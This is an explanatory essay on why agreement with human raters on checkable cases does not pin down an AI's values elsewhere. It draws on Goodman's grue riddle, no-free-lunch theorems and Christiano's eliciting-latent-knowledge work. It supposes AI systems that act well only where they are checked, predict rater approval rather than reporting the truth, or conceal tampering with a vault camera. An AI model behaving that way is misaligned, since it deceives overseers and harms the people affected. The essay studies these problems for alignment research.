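# Why agreement on checkable value judgments does not fix an AI's values elsewhere: Goodman's riddle applied to learned values

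## Checked value judgments and Goodman's riddle of induction

Developers teach AI systems much of what counts as good or bad by training them on human judgments. Those judgments cover a finite set of cases, and people can vouch for a judgment only where they can tell good from bad. The system also acts in other cases, including some that no human can assess. Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, and it is a problem of induction whether the system's agreement with people on the judged cases is evidence about the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman stated the relevant version of that problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with an example about the color of emeralds.

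Suppose a tenant finds a slow leak under the kitchen sink and asks an AI system what to do. The answer is to put a bucket under the pipe, write to the landlord today, and keep a copy of the letter. Almost any adult can tell whether this is good advice, and anyone in doubt can ask a plumber. Now suppose a government asks the same system for a plan to rebuild the national electricity grid over thirty years. The plan runs to 40,000 pages of interdependent control software, supply contracts and market rules, and it rests on engineering arguments that no specialist can follow from start to finish. Readers can check some of the pages, but nobody can reliably tell whether carrying out the whole plan would be good for the people who live there, even with years to spend and colleagues to consult.

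The leak is a *checkable* case because human judges can reliably tell whether a value judgment about it is right. The grid plan is *uncheckable* because no available human judge can reliably tell, even with time and help.

Whether a judgment can be checked is a separate matter from whether the question is precise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Few people could write a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet nearly everyone gets the answer right. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Most value judgments are fuzzy, but many can still be checked.

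Agreement among judges does not make a case checkable either, because judges can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

A body of work can also be too large for people to check, even when each item in it is checkable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

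### How a model learns from raters

The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model, which until then only continued text, to answer questions. They then ask people, called *raters*, which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* on these choices. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

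The usual reward model gives each answer a number, r, and treats the rater's choice between answers A and B as a matter of chance that depends on the gap between their numbers:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Nobody observes r directly, and Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy objective at best.

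After training, the reward model can score any text, including kinds of answer that raters never saw. It will score a section of the grid plan as readily as the advice about the leak. In effect it contains a *value function*, a rule that assigns each case a verdict or a score for how good it is. A value function's *extension* is the way it continues from the checked cases to all the others. The *intended extension* is the continuation that the people who gave the judgments meant, or would endorse.

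Training now uses more than raters' preferences. Lambert also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has made models much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The grid plan has no checkable answer, so this method can't be applied to it. For tasks that are hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues name two leading candidate approaches. One is to improve the judgments themselves, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can assess. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on the result carrying over to the harder ones.

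"Carrying over" is what machine learning researchers call *generalization*, meaning how well a trained model does on cases outside its training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the point that deduction forces no relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. For example, if ten points on a graph lie along a straight line, the line fits them, but so does a curve that passes through all ten and swings wildly in between and beyond. Choosing between the two requires something besides the points.

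That something else is the learner's *inductive bias*, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Bias here does not mean prejudice. Mitchell's list of useful biases includes factual knowledge of the domain, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with earlier lessons. A learner with no bias could only repeat its training examples and would have no basis for judging a new case.

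An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling any out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes such *soft* biases, which leave a very large set of solutions open but make some preferable, for example by adding a penalty for complexity to the measure of fit. On that account, a large neural network can represent the wild curve and still learn something close to the line. Whether the preference is a good one depends on the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a review of a proposed all-purpose theory of learning, concludes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, and that one always has to ask which kinds of data those assumptions suit.

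### Grue emeralds

David Hume set out the original problem of induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Bread of a certain look has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument that no reasoning supports this step. The step assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Logic alone cannot establish the principle, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume explained the step as a product of custom or habit.

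Goodman thought this was roughly right but incomplete, because people do not form habits about every regularity they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates the problem with two inferences of identical form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in this room is a third son does not support the claim that all men in the room are. The form of a generalization therefore does not determine whether its instances support it.

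The emerald example shows how hard it is to say what does. Fix a time *t* that still lies in the future, say the start of 2040. Goodman's invented predicate then works as follows:

- A thing is **grue** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

A gemologist's notebook records many emeralds, all of them green. They were all examined before *t*, so they are also all grue, and replacing "green" with "grue" throughout the notebook would leave every entry true. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", at least if support is a matter of having many instances and no counterexamples. But the next emerald, first examined after *t*, will be green if the green hypothesis is true and blue if the grue hypothesis is true, because a grue stone that nobody examined before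 *t* is blue.

An emerald can be grue without changing color, as Goodman later confirmed in print, although people often retell the example as if it must turn from green to blue. In *Goodman's original definition of grue*, Chow compares the wording across editions of the book and finds that the definition always depends on when someone *examines* the stone. If all emeralds are grue, the green ones happen to be those that people dig up and look at first.

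Goodman's riddle remains even if we grant Hume's opponent the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The principle does not specify in what respect they resemble each other. Nature would be uniform if later emeralds matched earlier ones in being green, and also if they matched in being grue, so even with a proof of the principle, the gemologist would not know which to expect. Hume asked what entitles people to extend a regularity at all, while Goodman set that question aside and asked which regularities they extend, and by what rule. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, calls the result a puzzle "about our inability to explain our own assumptions", and finds it more disturbing than Hume's.

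Most people at first think grue is a trick, because its definition mentions a particular time and they think a legitimate property's definition would not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended a version of this reply in 1947. He argued that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction, and that grue is positional, meaning that its definition refers to a particular time or place.

Goodman answered with a companion predicate, **bleen**. A thing is bleen if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. Now imagine people whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic color words. To explain the English words to them, one would have to say:

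- A thing is **green** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen.
- A thing is **blue** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is grue.

These definitions are correct. A green emerald first found in 2041, for example, is bleen because it is green and was not examined before *t*, so the second half of the definition of "green" applies to it. In this language the definition of "green" mentions a time, and its speakers could raise Carnap's objection against "green" word for word. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so no test based only on the form or definitions of the words can favor one over the other. English may well be the natural starting point, but saying so assumes what needed explaining.

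Goodman took it as obvious that "green" is *projectible*, meaning that we may properly extend it from observed to unobserved cases, and that "grue" is not. The riddle is to explain what makes them different. His own answer was based on entrenchment, which is roughly how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. Scorzato reports that after seventy years, no solution has won wide acceptance.

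### From emeralds to values

In the terms of machine learning, a learner that goes from the notebook to green emeralds has an inductive bias toward green. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) made the connection explicit for deep learning, and argued that researchers in the field now face questions much like Goodman's. The same connection holds when the thing learned is a value function:

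| Emeralds | Values |
| --- | --- |
| An emerald in the notebook | A checked case |
| The set time *t* | The limit of checkability |
| An emerald that nobody examines before *t* | An uncheckable case |
| "Green" | The intended value function |
| "Grue" | A rival value function |

A *rival* is a value function that agrees with the intended one on every checked case and differs elsewhere. To construct one, let V be the intended value function, with V(x) = +1 if case x is good and −1 if it is bad. Define R so that R(x) = V(x) when x is checkable and R(x) = −V(x) when it is not. Every verdict that raters can verify fits R as well as it fits V. Collecting more such verdicts does not help distinguish R from V, just as examining another thousand emeralds before *t* does not help the gemologist. Both functions assign +1 to the advice about the leak, but they assign opposite values to the grid plan.

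Formally, R and V can each be defined as the other with an added clause about checkability. Starting from R, V is the function that equals R(x) when x is checkable and −R(x) when it is not. This is Goodman's reply, and it applies directly to the obvious objection that R is just V with a clause added.

A rival can follow any rule beyond the checkable cases, not just one that reverses the intended verdicts. Another predicate that Chow collects from Goodman's book is "grund", which applies to green things examined up to *t* and to *round* things otherwise. Similarly, a value function could match human judgment on every checkable case and score all other plans by how little electricity they use or by how long they are.

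The analogy is imperfect. It assumes that people's intentions already determine what counts as good in cases they can't check, just as a stone has a color before anyone looks at it, and that may not always be true. The dividing lines also differ, because Goodman chose *t* arbitrarily, whereas the limit of checkability depends on real features of the cases, such as their length and technical depth. A learner might pick up on those features for ordinary reasons, so a rival value function could be much less contrived than grue.

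The other difference is that waiting will settle the question about emeralds. In 2040 someone will dig up an emerald, look at it, and rule out one of the two hypotheses. There is no particular date on which the grid plan becomes checkable. Carrying it out would produce some evidence, but that evidence would come late and be mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened to the country in thirty years. Bowkis and colleagues describe a worse problem with tests of whether an AI system is itself safe. A mistaken assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system, and the damage could come before anyone caught the error.

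## How rival value functions fit the same checked judgments

R, which reverses the intended verdict on every uncheckable case, is only one of the rivals to V. To count the others, let X be a finite set of cases and let C be the cases in X that people have checked. A value function V′ fits the checked judgments if V′(x) = V(x) for every x in C. Every function that fits, other than V itself, is a rival.

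Anyone can build such a function by copying V on the checked cases and then picking either verdict for each of the rest. Every pick is free, so the number of value functions that fit the checked judgments is

2^(|X| − |C|)

where |X| and |C| are the numbers of cases in the two sets. One of these functions is V, and all the others are rivals.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases and raters have checked 900 of them. Then 2^100 value functions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, fit those judgments. Each further check halves the number, but if only 980 of the cases are checkable, 2^20 = 1,048,576 functions will remain after all of them are checked. Raters can still offer opinions about the last 20 cases, but those opinions are unreliable, so the right value function may conflict with them.

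Of the 1,048,575 rivals left in this example, only R is wrong about all twenty cases. Twenty rivals are wrong about a single case, and 184,756 are wrong about exactly ten. There are far more possibilities if the cases get scores instead of verdicts. With whole-number scores from −10 to +10, there are 21^20 ways to score the same twenty cases, or about 2.8 × 10^26.

### Three value functions and one bad plan

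A small example shows what some of these rivals would do. Suppose an AI system scores plans, and each plan has two properties:

- **b**, its real benefit: how much better off it would leave people, from −10 to +10.
- **a**, its apparent benefit: how much better off it seems to leave them, on the same scale, when a careful rater reads it.

When raters can follow a plan from start to finish, they see what it would really do, so a and b are equal in every checked plan. Raters read in the grid plan's summary that power will be cheap, and the forecasts look sound, so a = +8. But the control software has a fault that no rater finds, and it will cause long blackouts once the old power stations have closed, so b = −5.

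The example has three value functions. V1, the intended one, equals b. V2 equals a. V3 equals b if a rater can follow the plan, and −b otherwise.

| Plan | Can a rater follow it? | b | a | V1 | V2 | V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a leaking pipe | Yes | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Close the only village clinic | Yes | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Add a bus route | Yes | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
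| Rebuild the grid | No | −5 | +8 | −5 | +8 | +5 |

All three functions have zero error on the three plans that raters can follow, and they would still have zero error on a million more plans of that sort. They differ only on the grid plan, where their scores are −5, +8 and +5.

The differences matter more when the system uses its scores to choose. When asked for the best of these four plans, a system that uses V1 picks the bus route, and one that uses V2 picks the grid plan. A system that uses V3 also picks the bus route, because +6 is higher than +5. But if we add another plan that nobody can follow, with b = −9, it scores +9 under V3 and ranks first. Among plans that raters can't follow, the most harmful always ranks highest under V3.

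V2 does not favor harm in this way. A plan that nobody can follow might have a = +8 and b = +7, and V2's score would be nearly right. But if the system drafts ten thousand such plans and keeps the one with the highest a, this selection will tend to favor a plan that looks better than it is.

The example assumes that raters never misjudge a plan they can follow, but real raters do. V2 is close to what a system would compute if it had learned to predict raters' approval, so if someone later corrects a rater's mistake, the corrected verdict is evidence against V2.

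### Which rivals are worth worrying about

Nearly all the rivals in the count follow no rule. Their verdicts are arbitrary, as if someone had tossed a coin for each case. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much pattern a list of labels has by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are far fewer short programs than long lists, so at most one in 512 of the possible lists of twenty uncheckable verdicts comes from a program of ten bits or fewer.

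A system whose value function matched the checked judgments but assigned the other verdicts at random would be wrong about roughly half of the uncheckable cases, which would be a serious problem if it ran an electricity grid. But training seems unlikely to produce such a function, because nothing in the checked cases would assign random verdicts to the others, and a network that generalizes does so by extending some pattern. The number of possible rivals also doesn't show how likely a learner is to end up with one.

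Rivals that switch where checking stops, such as V3 and R, follow a rule, and a system could locate the switch by features such as a plan's length. But there is no clear reason for the reversal, since nothing in the training data rewards a system for preferring harmful plans when nobody can follow them. A milder switch is more plausible. If care takes effort and raters reward only the care they can see, a system that is thorough on plans people can follow and careless on the rest will score as well as one that is always thorough. A system with some other aim would also have a motive to switch if it could tell when people were able to check its work, and that aim would determine what it did when they couldn't.

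V2 applies one principle to every plan, with no switch, and that principle happens to agree with the intended one wherever raters can check. If the checked plans that made people better off had always raised their incomes to the same degree, a value function that scored plans by income gains would be another rival of this sort. I think it's a mistake to dismiss these rivals in particular as philosophers' inventions.

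Every checked case that supports V1 supports the rival value functions equally, and a capable system can plan for the rivals as consistently as for the intended values.

A rival to V can still be harmless. *Adversarial examples* are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, though a person would not. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers are vulnerable to them, and so don't sort images quite as people do, yet may be reliable enough for their purpose. The essay also considers it plausible that more powerful systems could behave safely even if their motives were a tangle of strange drives. However, people know how reliable an image classifier is because they can label new images and count its mistakes, and they can't count an AI's mistakes this way when it judges plans that nobody can follow.

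### The no-free-lunch theorem

Machine learning has a well-known result that seems to make the position much worse. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several *no-free-lunch theorems*, according to which no learner beats another on unseen cases when one averages evenly over all possible labelings. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, restates them in terms of *off-training-set error*, which counts mistakes only on cases outside the training data. Recalling the training cases then earns a learner nothing. In symbols, one of the theorems is that the sum

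Σ_f P(c | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. Here f runs over all possible labelings, m is the number of training examples, and c is the off-training-set error.

Five cases are enough to see why. Suppose raters have checked three of them, with the verdicts good, good and bad. The other two can be labeled in four ways. Compare a learner that guesses "good, good" for them with one that guesses "good, bad":

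| True verdicts on cases 4 and 5 | Mistakes by the learner that guesses "good, good" | Mistakes by the learner that guesses "good, bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good, good | 0 | 1 |
| good, bad | 1 | 0 |
| bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| bad, bad | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

Both learners average one mistake on the two unseen cases. So does any other learner, because whatever it guesses, one of the four possible labelings of those cases makes it right twice, two make it right once, and one makes it wrong twice. The three checked verdicts could have come out in eight ways, and the same table applies to each, so every learner has an average error of 1/2 on the unseen cases over all 32 labelings of the five cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do the same count for an example in which someone has tasted six of eight kinds of oatmeal.

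The result covers even very odd learners, such as anti-cross-validation. *Cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the training data and keeps the method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst, yet the two perform equally well on the even average.

The theorem also depends on how one counts mistakes. Wolpert requires a "homogeneous" loss function, such as the plain count of wrong labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result can fail for loss functions that are not homogeneous, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) recalls the objection that a mistake in one direction may be worse than a mistake in the other. That is surely true of the grid plan. Suppose that approving a bad plan carries a loss of 10 and rejecting a good one a loss of 1. If each unseen plan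 is equally likely to be good or bad, a learner that approves them all has an average loss of 5 per plan, and one that rejects them all has an average loss of 0.5. Rejecting every plan does better, even though neither learner has learned anything about the unseen plans.

### What an even average leaves out

The theorem's result depends on averaging evenly over all labelings, so it doesn't show that training on checked judgments can do no better than chance on uncheckable cases. In the five-case example, half the labelings that fit the three checked verdicts make case 4 good and half make it bad, whatever those verdicts were. Weighting all labelings equally therefore assumes from the start that checked cases carry no information about the others, so all learners do equally badly on them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this assumption as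 "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that actual data come from a different sort of universe. If a trained network predicts a dataset's labels well, one can use it to compress them, storing the network and a short record of its mistakes in place of the full list. Goldblum and colleagues did this for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard collections of labeled images. The compression was far better than random labels would allow. They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If someone assigns n labels at random from k classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

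CE(p) ≥ ln k − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the classifier's cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the labels and equals ln k for blind guessing. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. With many labels and a classifier of fixed length, the subtracted term shrinks toward zero, so a classifier can do well on random labels only if it is long enough to store them. If the labels have a pattern, a short program can capture it.

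The same paper has evidence that neural networks lean toward simple patterns. The researchers turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, fed them to networks designed for computer vision, and could still prove that the networks would generalize. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, strongly favored number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained language models with random settings favored them somewhat. A learner with this bias can do well on many problems, provided those problems also have simple patterns.

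Evidence against random labelings removes a bad argument for pessimism about an AI's values, but it doesn't give us good reason to be optimistic. V1 and V2 are both patterned and look nothing like random labelings, so the evidence doesn't help us choose between them.

The guarantees that come with simplicity have a limit that matters here as well. One bound in the paper, for a classifier h that takes K bits to describe, is

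error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a 1,000-bit classifier makes no mistakes on 100,000 checked plans, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new plans is below about 6%. This strong guarantee covers only new plans drawn in the same way as the checked ones. If raters can only check plans they can follow, the guarantee is limited to such plans, and it applies equally to V1 and V2. A 40,000-page plan is unlike the checked plans, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a model's failures on test cases unlike its training data from the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems.

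Wolpert rejects the charge that the theorems assume a random universe. He describes them as a tool for finding out what a learner can guarantee without any assumptions. He thinks that pointing out that some labelings are more likely than others in the real world is not enough, because one has to say which ones. Every learner still has the same average performance if one averages over all possible ways of weighting the labelings instead of over the labelings themselves.

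His example uses two simple learners. One predicts that every unseen case will have whichever label was more common in the training data, and the other predicts the opposite. If all cases have the same label, the first learner is always right. But suppose every plan people can follow is good and every plan they can't follow is bad. If the learners train only on plans people can follow, the first will be wrong about all the other plans and the second will be right. The more sensible-looking learner fails here even though the world follows a simple pattern and isn't random.

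Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not accept the average over weightings either, since one can ask why those should count equally, just as one could ask it about the labelings. In their view Wolpert owes a reason for his even average, and his critics don't have to prove that some other weighting is correct. They keep a weaker claim that needs no average:

- For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

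We can confirm this with the five cases. If two learners see the same three verdicts and make opposite guesses about cases 4 and 5, then whatever the first one guesses, the truth could be the reverse, making it wrong about both cases and the second learner right about both. The weaker claim is more useful for values. If a system trained on checked judgments goes on to judge the grid plan correctly, the judgments alone cannot explain its success, because a system with a different inductive bias could have learned V2 or V3 from them.

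Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that standard learning methods are nonetheless justified. Such a method takes data and a *model*, which here means a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen to consider. Learning theory can show that the method does well relative to that set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) repeats this point and adds that no choice of hypotheses is justified in every situation. A developer would be in a good position if they could write down a set of value functions that included V1 but not V2 or V3. If the set includes all three, minimizing error on checked plans does not favor any one of them.

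### How the theorem differs from the riddle

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the no-free-lunch theorems as a formalization of Goodman's riddle. Both start from the fact that many continuations fit the same data. But Wolpert's theorems concern average performance, while Goodman asked which hypotheses deserve to be projected. A gemologist who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" have the same average error over all the ways later emeralds might be colored. Goodman would have agreed, but he would still have said that the first reasons well and the second badly, and he wanted to know why.

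Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar distinction. They read the riddle as the problem of describing which ways of extending a pattern count as induction. The theorems hold without a solution to this problem because they apply to every way of extending a pattern, sensible or not.

A good reason to reject the even average is enough to set aside Wolpert's original theorem, but it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because green emeralds and grue emeralds would each make a pattern. When Wolpert demands that his critics name a particular uneven weighting, he is in effect repeating Goodman's question about which pattern to expect.

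Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey also distinguishes limits on *induction* from limits on *identification*, and this distinction fits the case of values better. In a problem of induction, the data so far leave several candidates open, but more data can bring a learner closer to the truth. In a problem of identification, the process that produces the data loses the difference between the candidates, so no amount of data will recover it. The emerald case is a problem of induction because new emeralds keep turning up. Choosing between V1 and V2 is a problem of identification as long as the only data are verdicts on plans that raters can follow.

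### Whether the world corrects mistaken values

Besides checked verdicts, the consequences of a mistake could also correct a system. A mistaken factual belief tends to cause trouble sooner or later, and a capable system can notice the trouble and trace it back to the belief. Alignment researchers have argued that mistaken values lack this kind of correction. In a hypothetical example from an August 2026 version of the argument, a quirk in the training data teaches a model that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always begins with a 2. When the model relies on such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation gives nonsense. The model then finds the error and learns to distrust its hunch without being told that the hunch was wrong.

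Suppose that the raters who were meant to teach the model kindness gave slightly higher marks when it made people depend on it. The model ends up valuing both kindness and people's dependence on it. It may well detect this, but no calculation fails as a result. If it evaluates whether to stop valuing dependence, it has to use its existing values, which include dependence.

Skill at reasoning and planning helps with almost any task, so even a badly designed training task teaches some of it. But good values improve a system's score only where someone has designed the scoring to favor them, and small errors in that design can favor something else.

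A system that follows V2 could correctly predict that the grid plan will look excellent (a = +8) but leave people worse off (b = −5). It would still recommend the plan, because it scores plans by a. The blackouts would then confirm its prediction. Since the system has made no factual mistake, better knowledge of electricity, software or people would not change its recommendation.

The main reply is that people can see blackouts too. One commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more*, an online discussion of an earlier form of the argument, held that the feedback that counts is whatever people look at to judge how well an AI is doing. On this view, values do get corrected from outside, because developers notice bad results and retrain the system. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* made a related, optimistic argument that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers gain experience with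 each generation of models and can add whatever they find missing from the training data or from the written specification of how the model should behave. The commenter did not promise success, and allowed that the argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

These replies are right that nobody trains a system once and then leaves it alone. Each failure that people discover adds a case to C and rules out every value function that got it wrong. But people can correct only the failures they recognize, and they may recognize them late. Engineers might trace a blackout to the control software within a week. If a plan left the country somewhat poorer and less free after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, people might never recognize that the plan had failed.

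Another reply is that a model could learn the goal of having the values its trainers meant it to have. It would then treat any gap between its values and the intended ones as an error to fix, much as it treats a wrong logarithm. This would be very valuable if it worked. But the goal would itself have to come from training, and it has rivals too. One rival is the goal of having the values the trainers would approve of on inspection, which agrees with the intended goal wherever the trainers can inspect the result reliably.

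The contrast between facts and values is also less sharp than the logarithm example suggests, because some factual beliefs go untested. Nobody will soon observe how a new grid behaves in the worst storm in five hundred years. But beliefs about that storm depend on beliefs about wind, steel and electric current, which engineers test every day, and an error in those would show up elsewhere. Values have some connections of this kind, and a system might notice if its verdicts on the grid plan clashed with its verdicts on bus routes. Such a clash would count against the arbitrary rivals but not against V2, which applies the same standard to both.

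## What is good and what raters would approve

V2, which scores plans by their apparent benefit, is the rival that training could most directly produce, because the training signal records raters' approval. A system that tracked only approval would do exactly what its training rewarded.

### Accessible and inaccessible facts

Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Developers can test its predictions against what she then says. The model probably also represents some of what she is thinking, because her thoughts help explain her words, but nobody can test a report of her thoughts that way.

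Alignment researchers call a fact *accessible* if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. All other facts are *inaccessible*. For example, developers might train a model to predict the next minute, hour and day, and the simplest such model might contain a physical simulation that works just as well for a month. The month-ahead forecast would then be accessible although nobody had checked it. A person's thoughts are less likely to be accessible, because a model can predict what the person says without the extra machinery needed to describe those thoughts in sentences.

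People can't check whether the grid plan is good for them, so this information is accessible only if a model trained on checkable cases also judges the plan correctly. A model that states the wrong mass for Neptune has not made Neptune's mass accessible. Even a correct answer is of limited use if nobody has grounds to trust it, because a wrong answer might look the same.

Developers could avoid the problem by giving AI systems only goals that people can measure, but those systems might then sacrifice what people don't measure. Similarly, a company that made every decision by running quick experiments on easily measured results would erode everything it didn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality. A system with a harmful aim could pursue it more easily, because almost any measurable quantity could serve as that aim, whereas human welfare is one particular quantity that people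 may have no way to measure.

### Two policies with the same answers

Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) starts from the most obvious way to get at inaccessible facts. An AI learns to do a job, such as making money for its owner, and also to answer questions about the world. Its trainers train it on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it will then answer harder ones using everything it knows. For example, if it bought shares because it inferred from executives' meetings that a merger was coming, it should mention both when someone asks.

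The trainers want the AI to answer honestly, to the best of its ability. Christiano calls this rule the *intended policy*. Its rival, the *instrumental policy*, gives whatever answer will score best in training. Since people supply the scores, that mostly means saying what people would say or approve of, so a plainer name for it is the *rater-predicting policy*. The two policies agree on questions that people can answer, but they differ on whether the grid plan would leave the country better off. The intended policy answers no, while the rater-predicting policy answers yes because a careful reader would think so.

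Christiano reported in an essay that a large share of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had talked to expected to find some way to get capable models to generalize as intended. This hope is reasonable because a capable model already understands the situation, and reporting that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano gave two reasons for doubt in the same essay and a third in a follow-up.

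The most serious problem is that raters make mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video, and they sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball because they believed it was holding it. A policy that predicts the raters' judgments will match these mistaken labels, while a policy that reports whether the hand has grasped the ball will disagree with them.

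So the rater-predicting policy fits real data better than the intended policy does. Suppose raters give 10,000 verdicts of good or bad and get 2% of them wrong, always in ways that a good model of the raters could predict. The rater-predicting policy matches all 10,000 verdicts, and the intended policy misses 200. Suppose also that the learner weighs simplicity against fit by counting bits, as in the compression tests by Goldblum and colleagues. To reproduce the verdicts with the intended policy, it must also store a list of which 200 were wrong, which takes about 1,400 bits. The learner would therefore select the rater-predicting policy even if it were up to about 1,400 bits longer than the intended one. With a million verdicts and the same error rate, that margin grows to about 141,000 bits, so collecting more verdicts of this kind makes the problem worse.

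Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If a tired rater presses the wrong button at random, neither policy can predict it, so the mistake hurts both equally.

Trainers could ask for comparisons and use only those where one answer is clearly worse. A comment on *A problem and three ideas*, a related post, proposes this and adds that the two policies would have to do exactly equally well, since otherwise the one that predicts raters does better. So at best, the remedy makes the two policies equal again. It also shifts the data toward the easiest cases, which are least like the grid plan.

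Christiano's second reason is that an AI may already need to predict people to do its job. It can then reuse that ability to predict its raters, whereas answering honestly may require a new ability to translate its internal representations into language. This reason applies fairly strongly to language models, which first learn to predict human writing.

The third reason, from *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, applies even to an AI that has no other need to predict people. It may represent the world in terms that people don't use, so to answer a question about trees, it must first translate its representation into one that contains trees. The simplest translation might be to work out what a camera would show and then infer what a person would conclude from the footage. That gives correct answers unless the footage is misleading, as when the robot hand only appears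 to be holding the ball and the AI would say that it is.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned these worries into a research problem with a standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks perfect.

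The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. To get that knowledge out, developers add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two reporters do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what that representation says about it. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that. If the people labeling the training scenarios ever make a mistake, the human simulator does better.

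Christiano and colleagues set aside rivals that resemble grue, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary precautions against overfitting to exclude such a reporter, but the human simulator does not switch rules on a set date.

They then suggest improving the data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and afterwards label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would now make mistakes in training, but one that simulated an ideal observer, who considers every trick a human operator could think of, would make none. This second reporter would still fail when the AI used a trick no human could think of. AI assistance for the people who label the data would extend this limit but not remove it.

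Another approach is to penalize complexity, which would favor an honest reporter if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. It seems simpler, because it only has to locate a few concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator also has to work with however the predictor represents the world, so for a very large predictor it could be longer than the human simulator, whose size depends only on how people think. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make it work.

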